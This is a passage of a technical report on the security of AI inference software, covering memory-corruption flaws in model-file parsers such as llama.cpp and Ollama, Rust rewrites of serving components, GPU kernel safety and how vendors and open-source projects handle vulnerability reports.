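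| In the inference server, reading other users' prompts | A separate server for each customer | Any sandbox or TEE around a shared server |

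## Memory errors in model-file parsers and what safe languages prevent

Sandboxing a program does not fix the flaws in it. Many of the most serious flaws in native code that reads model files are memory errors. Developers can prevent these errors by checking every size a file declares or by using a language that does much of the checking automatically.

An out-of-bounds read may reveal data stored next to the memory a program reserved. An out-of-bounds write changes that data, which may include the address of code that the program will run next. An attacker who can change that address may be able to take control of the program.

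### How a wrong size corrupts memory

A GGUF file begins with a description of the model, which can include long lists of text strings. In January 2024, Cisco's Talos team and the data company Databricks separately found that llama.cpp did not properly check the number of strings a file declared. According to Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825*, an attacker could exploit this with a crafted file to run code. llama.cpp's developers fixed the flaw that month.

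The program kept a 16-byte record for each string. To load a list, it took three steps:

1. It read the number of strings, n, from the file.
2. It multiplied n by 16 and reserved that many bytes.
3. It read the strings one at a time and filled in a record for each.

A list of 1,000 strings needs 16,000 bytes, and everything works. But the program stored the result of the multiplication as a 64-bit number, which can't be larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1. Anything larger wraps round past zero, like a car's odometer. Suppose a file declares 2⁶⁰ + 1 strings:

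16 × (2⁶⁰ + 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 16, which wraps round to 16.

The program reserves 16 bytes, enough for one record, and then tries to write more than a billion billion records there. From the second record on, it writes into memory that belongs to something else, until the file runs out or something crashes.

Any of three checks would stop this:

| Check | What the program tests | Result when n = 2⁶⁰ + 1 |
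|---|---|---|
| Checked multiplication | Before multiplying, whether n is at most 2⁶⁰ − 1, the largest count that doesn't wrap | Rejects the file before reserving any memory |
| Bounds check | Before each write, whether the record lies inside the reserved memory | Writes the first record and stops before the second |
| Cap on n | Whether n is below a fixed limit, such as 2³⁰ | Rejects the file as soon as it reads n |

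Only the cap also limits how much memory a file can make the parser allocate. A count of 2⁴⁰ doesn't wrap, but it would require 16 TiB. A recent copy of llama.cpp's parser on Hugging Face caps arrays at 2³⁰ elements, which still allows 16 GiB for these records. Comparing n with the file size gives a tighter limit. Each string takes at least eight bytes to store its length, so a 1 MiB file can't hold more than 131,072 strings.

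Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes five heap overflows (writes past the end of memory that a program reserved while running) that Databricks found. In one, the program added 1 to a string's length, so the largest possible length wrapped to zero. Databricks reported the flaws on January 23, and llama.cpp's developers merged the fixes six days later. llama.cpp's *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows (ggml/709)* lists overflow prevention, a stricter limit on the number of items, and checks that the program received the memory it requested.

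### Repeated flaws in llama.cpp

These fixes did not end the problem, because a C++ program needs correct checks everywhere it uses a size from the file.

OSV's *llama.cpp Vulnerable to Buffer Overflow via Malicious GGUF Model* (2025) describes a bug in which llama.cpp converted the length of a piece of text to a signed 32-bit number before checking it. A very large length could become negative and pass the check. The program then copied the text using the original length.

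A month later, NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) listed an overflow in the function that reads GGUF files. According to the GitHub advisory, it happened while the program added up the sizes of the model's arrays. The fix was incomplete, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes a way around it in the same function. As a result, loading a file could write at least 528 bytes of data past the end of the reserved memory.

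Also in March 2026, llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) disclosed that an integer overflow could occur when calculating an array's size. The function could return 4 MB for an array with a declared size in the exabytes, so a later check used the wrong number. Release b7824 fixed this flaw and b8146 fixed the previous one, so operators need at least b8146 for both fixes.

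*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reported ten more vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. The two most severe were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has freed. llama.cpp's server can unload an idle model to save memory. When a request arrived, the server checked that the model was loaded, but it could then unload the model while still reading the request. The next step would use memory that no longer held the model.

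A bounds check doesn't help here, because the position was valid when the program stored it. Tokarev and Itach showed that an attacker could influence what the server read next, but they did not achieve running code on it. When they checked on June 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws, including these two, had no official patch, so they published their own patches. Operators can avoid the two server flaws by leaving the idle-unloading feature off.

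### What Rust and Go guarantee

Memory-safe languages make some of these checks automatic. Rust and Go are the two that matter most for model loaders, and they work differently.

| Mistake | C++ | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access past the end of an array | May read or change other data | The program stops | The program stops |
| Use of memory after freeing it | May read or change other data | The compiler rejects the program | The language frees memory only when nothing refers to it |
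| Unsigned multiplication that is too large | Wraps | Wraps in release builds, stops in debug builds | Wraps |
| Request for far too much memory | Fails or crashes | Fails or crashes | Fails or crashes |

Programmers call the controlled stop a panic. In Go, unlike in Rust, two threads that change the same data at once can corrupt it.

In either language, the 2024 flaw would have let a file crash the program but not take it over. Programmers normally request memory for n items and let the language calculate the total size, and the program panics if that size is impossibly large. If a programmer wrote the multiplication explicitly and the result wrapped, the program would panic when it reached the second record.

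Both languages also let programmers turn off some of this protection. Rust has `unsafe` blocks and Go has an `unsafe` package, which people use to handle raw memory addresses, often for speed or to work with C code. In that code, the programmer is responsible for the checks.

C and C++ code also keeps its flaws when a program written in a safer language calls it. The documentation for llama-crab, which lets Rust programs use llama.cpp, describes its low-level layer as "unsafe by design". The project's safer layer on top can stop a Rust programmer from misusing llama.cpp, but the C++ parser still reads the file.

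A memory-safe loader doesn't by itself protect code on the GPU either. Keys traced a case in GPTQModel, a model-compression tool, where values from a model file made GPU code read outside an array. A loader written in Rust would have prevented this only if it checked that those values were consistent with each other.

No programming language can guarantee that a program's logic is right. A key check that misses a route, as vLLM's does, would have the same flaw if it were written in Rust.

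### Sixty flaws in four inference programs

Sen, Longoria and Liu, in *LIMA*, collected 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in four programs for running models: 25 in vLLM, 15 in llama.cpp, 15 in Ollama and 5 in LocalAI, a server written in Go. "LIMA" is their name for flaws that a program exposes when it loads an untrusted model file. They labelled each vulnerability independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and ended up with six classes:

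| Class | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files (LIMA) | 25 | 42% |
| Poor checking of users' requests | 17 | 28% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 7 | 12% |
| Exposed network services | 5 | 8% |
| Cache poisoning and information leaks between users | 4 | 7% |
| Weaknesses in web interfaces | 2 | 3% |

Model files and unsafe deserialization together account for 32 of the 60 flaws (53%). Sen and colleagues group them because in both cases the program uses values it should have checked first. The remedies differ, though, because a memory-safe language doesn't prevent unsafe deserialization. All seven deserialization flaws were in vLLM, which is written mostly in Python, a memory-safe language, and used pickle between its processes.

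Only part of the 42% is memory errors. It includes 11 cases of memory corruption in llama.cpp, seven crashes and four file-system flaws in Ollama, and three cases where something in the model file could run as code. If llama.cpp had been written in a safe language, its 11 cases would probably have been crashes or clean errors, as would three flaws in which it accepted raw memory addresses over the network. Together, these are 14 of llama.cpp's 15 flaws but only 23% of the whole collection. The benefit of a safe language therefore depends heavily on which program is rewritten.

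llama.cpp and Ollama's own Go parser make the most useful comparison because both read GGUF files. Sen and colleagues found that the same header fields caused memory overflows in C++ and crashes in Go. For example, both parsers converted a very large string length to a signed number, and the negative result passed the length check. llama.cpp then copied the oversized text, while Ollama's parser panicked because Go does not allow a negative length.

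Sen and colleagues are right that the choice of language doesn't remove the underlying validation problem, but their conclusion understates the difference between a crash and code execution. An operator can restart a server that has crashed, whereas an attacker who runs code on it may steal credentials before anyone notices.

The study covers only published flaws in four popular programs, so the shares partly reflect where researchers have looked.

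### How Ollama leaked memory despite Go

CVE-2026-7482 seems to contradict this, because it let outsiders read the memory of Ollama, which is written largely in Go. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives a severity of 9.1 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected.

The flaw was in quantization, which converts a model's numbers to a different format, usually to make the model smaller. A GGUF file declares the shape of each array, and Ollama multiplied the dimensions to get the number of values to convert. It never checked that the file contained that many. If a file declared 1,000 two-byte numbers but contained only 100, the conversion would read 2,000 bytes, 1,800 of them from whatever else was in Ollama's memory. Ollama would then save the result as a new model.

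Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that the flaw could expose users' prompts, the operator's instructions to the model and environment variables, which often contain secrets. Because Ollama has no login, anyone who could reach a server could exploit the flaw.

Ordinary Go code would have panicked at the 101st number. Ollama's source code from before the fix shows two ways around that protection:

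- For four-byte numbers, Ollama used `unsafe.Slice`, a Go function that treats a stretch of memory as an array of whatever length the programmer gives it.
- For other formats, Ollama passed the data to a conversion routine written in C, along with the declared number of values.

Cyera blames Go's `unsafe` package. CERT/CC describes what appears to be the same flaw under another number and also names `unsafe.Slice`. But Cyera's demonstration used two-byte numbers, so the C routine read the data. Both routes lacked the same check, and neither had Go's bounds checks.

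On February 24, 2026, Ollama's developers made a small fix, adding a check that the size of the data matches the declared shape. They didn't mention security in their description of the change, and the CVE wasn't published until May 1, so for two months users had little reason to update quickly.

The case supports using safe languages, as long as people review the exceptions carefully. According to Cyera, Ollama used `unsafe` in only one place, and the flaw was there. A reviewer can search for `unsafe` and for calls to C much faster than they can check every array in a C++ program.

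### Small files that exhaust memory

Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning library in Rust, shows that a model file can still exhaust memory when bounds checks work. A GitHub issue listed five places where its GGUF loader used an unlimited number from the file to decide how much memory to reserve or how long to keep looping. A file smaller than 64 bytes could make it request about 32 GB. This doesn't corrupt memory, but it can bring down the server or the whole machine.

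Candle's developers then added limits, as safetensors already had for its header, but pjdurden (2026), in *fix(gguf): bound tensor size against file before allocating*, noticed that these didn't cover the model's arrays. Candle limited the number of dimensions in an array to four but didn't limit the size of each one, so multiplying the sizes could overflow and wrap, as in llama.cpp. Rust panics on such an overflow in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but by default the result wraps silently in the release builds that people run.

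pjdurden proposed checked multiplication and a comparison with the bytes left in the file. By June 12, Candle had a size check for arrays, but its arithmetic could still wrap, and pjdurden's correction was waiting for approval.

Ollama's Go parser has had the same problem. VulnCheck's *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* describes how a file under 1 KB could crash the server. Ollama can recover from many panics and keep serving other users, but running out of memory is fatal in Go and ends the whole program. A memory limit on the container protects other programs on the machine but doesn't prevent Ollama from crashing.

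### Making C++ parsers safer

Replacing a large C++ program takes a long time, and its developers can reduce the risk in the meantime.

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically altered inputs to see what breaks. For file parsers, a fuzzer usually starts with valid files and changes parts of them, because the parser would reject random bytes almost immediately. In the 2024 llama.cpp flaw, any count of 2⁶⁰ or more made the multiplication wrap. Those counts make up 15 of every 16 possible values, so even crude fuzzing of that field should have exposed the missing check.

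Sen and colleagues built a more targeted tool, LIMAScan, which makes files and requests based on known kinds of flaw. It ran 33 tests in 245 seconds and found seven new vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, Ollama and LocalAI. One test file gave its number of metadata entries as more than four billion. llama.cpp rejected it, because its developers had fixed that flaw in 2024, but LocalAI's parser ran out of memory. LIMAScan also found 13 known vulnerabilities, which the study presents as still unpatched. Nine of those were in vLLM 0.8.3, which was already about a year old, so they are weak evidence about current vLLM.

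Tools that look mainly for crashes can miss leaks. LIMAScan tested Ollama 0.17.0, which still had CVE-2026-7482, and didn't report it.

Sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to a test version of a program, help developers find memory errors. The best known, AddressSanitizer, puts guard zones around each piece of reserved memory and stops the program if it touches one. In Cisco Talos's test of llama.cpp, the program had reserved 192 bytes, room for 12 records. AddressSanitizer stopped it at the start of the 13th and reported the exact line of code. Tokarev and Itach used the same tool to confirm that one thread was freeing the model while another was using it. AddressSanitizer typically makes programs about twice as slow, so developers rarely use it in production. It also finds only the errors that a test triggers, so people often combine it with fuzzing.

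Hardened libraries add checks to the version of a program that users run. Some C++ standard libraries have a mode that stops the program if it reads or writes past the end of a standard list or string. This mode wouldn't have prevented the 2024 flaw, because that code allocated memory manually and wrote to raw addresses. The newer parser uses C++'s standard lists and strings, so a hardened library could now catch more errors.

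Developers can also parse the file in a separate sandboxed process with no credentials, network access or user data. If the file corrupts that process, the attacker gains very little. This could have contained the Ollama leak too, since the process converting the file would have had no other users' prompts in its memory.

Copying gigabytes of weights between processes would be slow, so a practical design might send only the file's header to the sandboxed parser and let the main server read the weights directly. The server would still need to check every size and position the parser returned, because an attacker who controlled the parser could send false ones.

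## Which parts of the stack have been rewritten in Rust

Much of the code that receives and prepares requests is now in Rust, while the code that does the arithmetic on GPUs is still mainly C++ and CUDA. Most developers switched for speed, and most of the code they replaced was Python, which was already memory-safe. The security benefit is therefore smaller than the amount of new Rust code suggests.

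| Component, from the network inwards | What the Rust code replaces | Status in early December 2026 | Memory errors it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | Python | All routing in Rust, other parts still moving | Few |
| Shepherd Model Gateway | Python code inside inference servers | Separate Rust program | Few |
| NVIDIA Dynamo's frontend | Python request handling | Rust by default, for supported models | Few |
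| vLLM's frontend | Python | Optional | Few |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | Python tokenizers | Rust library with a Python interface | Few |
| safetensors library | Pickle loading | Rust library with a Python interface | Some, in the header parser |
| Candle and mistral.rs | PyTorch or llama.cpp, for people who switch | Complete engines in Rust | Many, outside the GPU code |
| vLLM's GPU code | Nothing yet | C++ and CUDA | None |

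### Python's interpreter lock

Standard Python has a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time. Extra processor cores don't help a busy server much if all its threads are waiting for it.

vLLM ran into this in 2024. Under light load, a small Llama model could produce a token every 13 milliseconds, so the server had to send each user about 76 pieces of text a second. With hundreds of users, the code that sent the text competed for the lock with the code that kept the GPU busy. vLLM's developers fixed this without Rust, by moving the two into separate processes. Operators can also run several copies of the API server, according to a copy of vLLM's documentation on Mintlify.

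As GPUs got faster, the remaining Python code became the bottleneck again. PyTorch's *SMG*, on the Shepherd Model Gateway, reports that tokenization was holding up both vLLM and SGLang. Both servers already used tokenizer libraries written in Rust or C++, but they called those libraries through Python, so Python's global interpreter lock still limited them.

### LiteLLM's gateway

LiteLLM announced in June 2026 that it would move its gateway to Rust one part at a time. Its users wanted a faster gateway, and the Python version used so much memory under load that their systems sometimes shut it down. The company published these figures:

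| | Python gateway | Rust gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 453 | 6,782 |
| Memory under load | 359 MB | 32 MB |
| Delay added to each request | About 7.5 ms | About 0.05 ms |

Users will hardly notice the shorter delay. If a model takes 500 milliseconds to answer, the Python gateway adds only 1.5% to the wait. For a company that runs many copies of the gateway, the savings in memory and machines matter more.

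A rival's test in August gave a much lower figure. agentgateway (2026) measured 984 requests per second for LiteLLM 1.98.0 with its Rust mode on, against 35,502 for its own gateway, which is also written in Rust. The test lasted three seconds, used a fake model provider and ran LiteLLM with two workers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary deployments. But it suggests that LiteLLM's Rust mode was slower in August than LiteLLM's all-Rust gateway, probably because Python still handled the network connections.

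The same test recorded a typical delay of 32 milliseconds for LiteLLM. This is compatible with LiteLLM's figure of 0.05 milliseconds because the test kept 32 requests in progress at all times. At 984 requests per second, each request had to take about 32 ÷ 984 seconds, or 33 milliseconds, and most of that was probably spent queuing.

LiteLLM's routing code, which chooses which provider or deployment answers a request and what to do if it fails, has run entirely in Rust since version 1.110.0. The developers deleted the old version, more than 50,000 lines of Python. They then planned to handle requests to `/v1/messages` entirely in Rust by December 1, with about one-twentieth of the latency. That plan covered only common settings and providers that natively support Anthropic's request format. The broader goal in June was a server that handles all traffic in Rust, including authentication and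 rate limiting.

The LiteLLM flaws described earlier were mostly mistakes in checking keys and permissions, and none was a memory error. A Rust program can make the same mistakes. Moving authentication to Rust also carries some risk, because developers have to rewrite the code that guards the provider keys. LiteLLM switches a route to Rust only after the new code passes parity tests, which check that it behaves like the old code. These tests should catch accidental differences, but they could also preserve a vulnerability from the Python code.

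### The Shepherd Model Gateway

The Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG) takes over most of an inference server's CPU work. It tokenizes prompts, prepares images, extracts tool calls from the model's answers and stores chat histories. The inference server receives and returns tokens over gRPC.

SMG's developers also rewrote major parts of Hugging Face's image processing in Rust. The rewrite could prevent memory errors if it replaced the C and C++ libraries that decode image files, but much of what they describe is resizing and rearranging already decoded image data.

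In 1,082 pairs of tests comparing gRPC with ordinary web requests, there was no clear difference with one request at a time, but gRPC gave about 8% more throughput with 256 at once. In the most extreme case, a 70-billion-parameter model with long prompts produced 1,150 tokens per second with gRPC and 327 with ordinary web requests. These tests measure the benefit of a more compact message format, so they don't measure how much of SMG's speed comes from Rust.

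A router can also be fast without being written in Rust. Anyscale reports that Ray Serve LLM, part of the mostly Python and C++ Ray project, matched the total throughput of vLLM's Rust router across eight copies of a very small model. Anyscale has an interest in that result, but a small model is a fair choice for this test because it makes router delays easier to see.

Operators can add their own filters to SMG as WebAssembly plugins, small programs that run in a sandbox inside the gateway. This sandboxing does more for security than the choice of language. Older versions of LiteLLM did not properly confine custom filters. According to PyTorch, companies running SMG in production include Google Cloud, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud.

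### vLLM's Rust frontend

vLLM's Rust frontend replaces the API server process and leaves the engine core and GPU workers unchanged. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the original project page from a company whose engineers work on vLLM, describes its layers. A chat request passes through them like this:

1. The web layer receives the request in the same OpenAI-compatible format as before.
2. The chat layer combines the conversation into one text, using the template the model expects.
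3. The text layer cuts this into tokens.
4. The engine client packs the tokens as msgpack and sends them through a ZeroMQ socket to the engine core, which is still in Python.
5. The engine core sends new tokens back. The frontend turns them into text, separates out any reasoning or tool calls, and streams the answer to the user.

Operators turn on vLLM's Rust frontend by setting `VLLM_USE_RUST_FRONTEND=1` before the usual `vllm serve` command. Python still starts first, then launches the Rust server as a subprocess and passes it the network socket that users connect to and the engine's location. Operators can also run the frontend on a different machine from the engines, but messages between them then cross the network, so vLLM's advice to isolate that network still applies.

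For requests that need a lot of preprocessing, the Rust frontend reportedly handles 837 per second, compared with 162 for the Python one. That gain of about five times is close to a best case. If the GPU is already the bottleneck, a faster frontend can shorten the wait for the first token but can't make the GPU produce tokens faster.

vLLM's Rust frontend is still optional. The project introduced it as an experiment in version 0.22.0, and its source code was in the main repository by 0.23.0, according to vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)*. In the December 4 PyTorch Foundation update *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, Simpson (2026) calls it opt-in.

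Inferact's page doesn't mention security as an aim. The Rust frontend would have prevented few of vLLM's known flaws, because the Python server it replaces was already memory-safe and the pickle flaws were mostly in other connections. One modest benefit is that Rust has no built-in pickle loader, which gives developers a strong reason to use a data-only format for anything the frontend receives. The engine core and workers can still use pickle elsewhere.

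The new frontend also has its own code for handling web addresses, so tests of the Python server may not apply to it. Operators who switch should recheck which routes work without a key.

### NVIDIA Dynamo

Dynamo's frontend uses Rust by default, but the Rust code supports only some models that accept images or other media. NVIDIA says it supports the model families that `llm-multimodal` can handle. This Rust library appears to be the one of that name from SMG's developers. For other models, operators can use a Python path that passes the work to vLLM's code.

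The part of Dynamo that connects to vLLM is further behind. NVIDIA recommends the Python version for production and describes the Rust version as a development preview, which users must enable at build time. NVIDIA's *Writing a Rust Unified Backend* describes a common interface for engines in either language. The interface is in beta and still lacks some features of the existing backends.

### Libraries and complete engines

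Hugging Face's tokenizers library has a core written in Rust, but people install it as a Python package and call it from Python, so most can use it without noticing the Rust. Its main selling point is speed. It also processes untrusted text, so C++ would have been a worse choice because it lacks Rust's memory safety.

safetensors is the clearest case of a rewrite with a security aim. Most of the protection comes from the format, so a careful Python loader could have provided it too, but Rust limited the oversized-shape flaw that auditors found to a crash.

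Of the Rust projects, Candle and mistral.rs replace the most of the stack. They can load a model, process prompts and generate text without Python or PyTorch. Switching from llama.cpp to either one replaces a C++ file parser with a Rust one, and the parser is where the choice of language should matter most. Nearly all the llama.cpp flaws that Sen and colleagues collected were of the kind Rust guards against, whereas the reported flaws in Candle's GGUF loader were less serious.

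Only people who switch get this benefit. Anyone still using llama.cpp depends on its C++ parser, and none of the Rust projects in the table replaces that parser inside llama.cpp.

### Why GPU code is hard to make safe

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of GPU threads run at the same time, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Factory's *vLLM* notes that vLLM has a substantial library of GPU kernels in C++ and CUDA.

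The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* show that this code still has the kinds of errors that safe languages are meant to catch. They list number overflows in several kernels, a heap overflow in communication between GPUs, and races in which threads used the same memory in the wrong order. One overflow appeared only with long prompts. For example, suppose a kernel stores 8,192 values for each token and tracks its position in the array with a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A prompt of 300,000 tokens needs positions up to about 2.46 billion, so the number wraps to a negative value and points to memory before the start of the array. These errors are listed as bugs, with no indication of whether an attacker could exploit them, but a Rust frontend would not have prevented any of them.

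Writing the kernels in ordinary Rust doesn't solve the problem. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program starts a kernel by passing it raw memory addresses and plain numbers. The Rust compiler may have checked the ownership of each array before the kernel starts, but the ownership information doesn't reach the GPU. Inside the kernel, programmers also need `unsafe` code for basic techniques such as sharing memory between threads.

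Elibol and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built a system called cuTile Rust that carries Rust's ownership rule over to the GPU. The rule allows either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number that can only read it. Suppose a kernel adds two arrays of 1,024 numbers. cuTile Rust works as follows:

1. The program splits the output array into eight pieces of 128 numbers.
2. It starts eight small GPU programs and gives each one the exclusive right to write to one piece.
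3. All eight can read both input arrays, but none can change them.
4. The main program can't touch the output until the GPU has finished.

No two of these GPU programs can write to the same place, so they can't overwrite each other's results. Overwriting results by mistake is easy in a CUDA-style kernel. In the researchers' example, the programmer leaves one coordinate out of the output position. The kernel still compiles and runs, but different parts of the calculation write over one another.

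Programs written in the safe part of cuTile Rust have been proved free of data races, which occur when one thread changes data while another uses it without coordination. The proof doesn't cover access beyond the end of an array, so programs still need to check for that as they run. Simple checks added 17% to 22% to the running time of two important kernels. The compiler removes checks it can prove unnecessary and moves most of the others to before the kernel starts or outside its busiest loop. With these changes, the two kernels ran about as fast as versions with no checks.

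To test a complete model, the researchers built Grout, an engine for Qwen3 models. It generated 171 tokens per second with a 4-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, about as fast as vLLM and SGLang. The test ran one request at a time, so it doesn't show whether Grout could match them on a busy server. Of Grout's 25 kernels, 22 needed no `unsafe` code, and the other three had six lines of it in total, few enough for a person to review carefully.

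Candle and mistral.rs can optionally use cuTile Rust, but both still rely mainly on ordinary CUDA kernels. Safer GPU languages may become more valuable as AI writes more of this code. *vLLM Singapore Meetup* (Simpson, 2026) reports that monthly code submissions to support one family of NVIDIA cards rose from 6 to 121 with help from AI coding agents. Human reviewers can't examine 121 changes as closely as 6, so a compiler that rejects whole classes of mistakes would help.

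### What bindings leave unchecked

Most of these projects mix languages and connect them with code called bindings. Dynamo uses PyO3, a library that lets Rust and Python call each other. This is relatively safe because a Python object carries its type and size, which PyO3 can check when it converts the object.

C and C++ functions usually take an array as a memory address and a separate length. If Rust code passes a C++ function an array of 100 numbers but gives its length as 1,000, Rust's compiler can't detect that the function will read past the end, because it can't check the C++ code. Nor can it detect whether the function keeps the address and uses it after Rust has freed the memory. Programmers have to mark such calls `unsafe` and check for both errors themselves. Ollama's memory leak involved the same mistake between Go and C.

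vLLM's C++ code is moving to a stable interface with PyTorch, and Simpson reports that the first stage is complete. This should keep compiled code working across PyTorch versions. It doesn't make the C++ code memory-safe.

### What a rewrite costs

Code rewritten in Rust can compile and still give wrong results. vLLM's Semantic Router, which chooses a model for each request, uses Candle to interpret images. According to vLLM, its developers had to track down a difference between the Rust image encoder and the original. If a router uses images to apply a company's policies, a wrong result could send a request to a model that shouldn't receive it.

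vLLM's frontend has had similar problems. Version 0.29.0 fixed a difference in how the Rust frontend built prompts for GLM-5.2, a Chinese language model. Mistakes like this are hard to spot because nothing crashes. The model receives slightly different text and may give worse answers.

New frontends also lack features at first. According to vLLM, its Rust frontend gained video and audio support only in version 0.26.0, four versions after it appeared. In 0.29.0, the Python frontend began to accept precomputed video data, so the Rust developers had one more feature to match. That release contained 594 changes from 277 people, many of whom may never work on the Rust frontend.

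As long as vLLM has both frontends, developers may have to fix a security problem twice. In version 0.29.0, they stopped vLLM from writing its API key to the ordinary startup logs and separately fixed the log that records the launch of the Rust frontend. Dynamo has a similar problem because it has its own parsers for tool calls and reasoning. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* lets operators use the engine's parsers instead, so they can avoid a faulty parser, but developers still have to maintain both sets.

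LiteLLM deleted the Python version of its router as soon as the Rust version took over. Operators who find a fault in the new router therefore can't switch back to the old one without installing an older release, which may lack recent security fixes.

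## How vendors and open-source projects handle vulnerability reports

Every part of the stack, whatever language it is written in, will have flaws that outsiders find before its developers do. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing details. Large vendors have a product security incident response team (PSIRT) to receive these reports, arrange fixes and publish advisories. In open-source projects, a few maintainers often do this on top of their other work.

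### From a private report to an installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds a way for outsiders to run code on an inference server, and the vendor has a PSIRT. The report then goes through these steps:

1. The researcher sends the details through a private channel, such as a security email address or GitHub's private reporting form.
2. The PSIRT reproduces the attack, works out which versions have the flaw and finds the engineers responsible for that code.
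3. It scores the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.
4. It assigns or requests a CVE number.
5. The engineers write a fix, and the PSIRT tests it against the original attack and variations of it.
6. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until the release. During this embargo, the PSIRT may warn companies that ship the software in their own products.
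7. The vendor releases the new version with an advisory that lists the affected versions and any workaround.
8. Those other companies update their products, and operators install the result.

The last step can fail if the fix depends on other software, as when vLLM's users also had to upgrade PyTorch.

Only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign a CVE number. NVIDIA and Red Hat are authorities for their own products, and GitHub assigns numbers for advisories that open-source projects publish through it. A finder can also ask MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE system, but this may be slow. When Cyera reported the memory leak in Ollama, the maintainers asked Cyera to get the CVE number itself. Cyera applied to MITRE on March 2, 2026, and still had no number almost eight weeks later. It then asked Echo, another numbering authority, which assigned one in two days.

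### NVIDIA's process

NVIDIA's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) accepts reports by encrypted email and through Intigriti, a company that runs disclosure programmes. Some projects also take reports on GitHub, though NVIDIA's *Report a Security Vulnerability* describes the PSIRT as the fastest route. On its Intigriti page, NVIDIA asks for a demonstration against the latest public version, with instructions its engineers can follow. In the 90 days to late May 2026, reporters waited on average less than five days for a first response and more than three weeks for a decision. These averages cover all of NVIDIA's products, and the page gives no figure for the time to a fix.

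The PSIRT scores each flaw with CVSS version 3.1. NVIDIA normally publishes a security bulletin for flaws that score 4.0 or higher and mentions lower-scoring ones only in the product's release notes. It holds a bulletin back until enough fixes or workarounds exist, or until it has plans to publish them. If a flaw is already public or attacks seem likely, NVIDIA may publish a "security notice" sooner, before it has a complete set of patches. It does not guarantee a fix for every flaw.

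NVIDIA investigates flaws in alpha and beta releases that aren't intended for production, but doesn't give those flaws CVE numbers. A flaw in Dynamo's preview Rust connection to vLLM might therefore never appear in the databases that vulnerability scanners use.

NVIDIA's disclosure rules also differ between pages. Its general policy, last updated in February 2022, invites researchers to discuss a flaw publicly once a fix is out. The rules on its Intigriti page forbid any disclosure without written permission, so a researcher who reports there should agree on disclosure terms at the start.

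In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) told users of Triton Inference Server, which runs models from several frameworks, to move to version r26.03 or later. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists eight flaws and rates one high, four medium and three low. According to NVIDIA's CVE record (2026), the company reserved a number for one of them, an authentication bypass, on January 21 and published the details on May 20, 119 days later. The version number suggests a March release. If so, the fix was available for weeks before most operators had reason to treat it as urgent.

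NVIDIA's policy sets no publishing schedule, and the Triton bulletins haven't followed an obvious one. heise online's *AI Tools* covered another 2026 bulletin with five Triton flaws, four of them rated high. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a further update. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06 as vulnerable, so operators who had installed r26.03 in May needed to upgrade again. Subscribing to NVIDIA's notifications is more reliable than checking on a fixed day.

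NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* says the company also scans the container images in NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its paid software collection, during development, before publication and afterwards. NVIDIA says it won't publish an image with a known critical or high-severity flaw. The scans match packages against lists of known flaws, so they are better at finding outdated components than new mistakes in NVIDIA's own code.

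### How open-source projects compare

The table draws on vLLM's security policy as of June 2026, the policies distributed with PyTorch 2.6.0 and Ollama 0.9.0, and a July 2026 CERT/CC notice about SGLang. The PyTorch and Ollama policies are the oldest of these sources, and either may have changed since.

| Project | Private channel | Who handles reports | How users learn about a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
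| PyTorch | GitHub form | PyTorch's developers | GitHub advisories |
| vLLM | GitHub form | A team of four named people | GitHub advisories, with a reference in the release notes |
| SGLang | Apparently GitHub, where the reporter's six advisories are | Nobody that CERT/CC could reach | CERT/CC published the July flaws |
| Ollama | General contact address | "Maintainer team", with no names | No commitment to publish advisories |

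Neither vLLM's policy nor Ollama's lists supported versions. Their users should therefore expect fixes only in new releases, which may also change other things.

vLLM has the most detailed arrangements of the four. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* makes its named team responsible for assessing reports, writing advisories and coordinating releases. For critical and high-severity flaws, developers prepare the fix in a private copy of the code. For moderate and low ones, they submit it publicly, because these flaws don't let an attacker run code or steal much data, and more people can then review the fix.

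The vLLM team may also give some organisations private notice, typically a few days before a release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this arrangement in August 2025, when only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. Companies can now also qualify through a large internal deployment, an established security team or regular contributions to vLLM. The team can remove any member that leaks information. Small operators, who probably need the most time to react, still learn of a flaw only when it becomes public.

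### Behaviour that developers consider intended

Developers and researchers often disagree about whether a dangerous feature is a vulnerability, as they did over Ray's missing login. PyTorch's developers publish a list of risks that they don't consider vulnerabilities, which researchers can at least check before they write a report. GitLab's advisory database has an entry for unsafe deserialization in the part of PyTorch that sends work between machines. The entry is now marked as withdrawn because it "describes known functionality".

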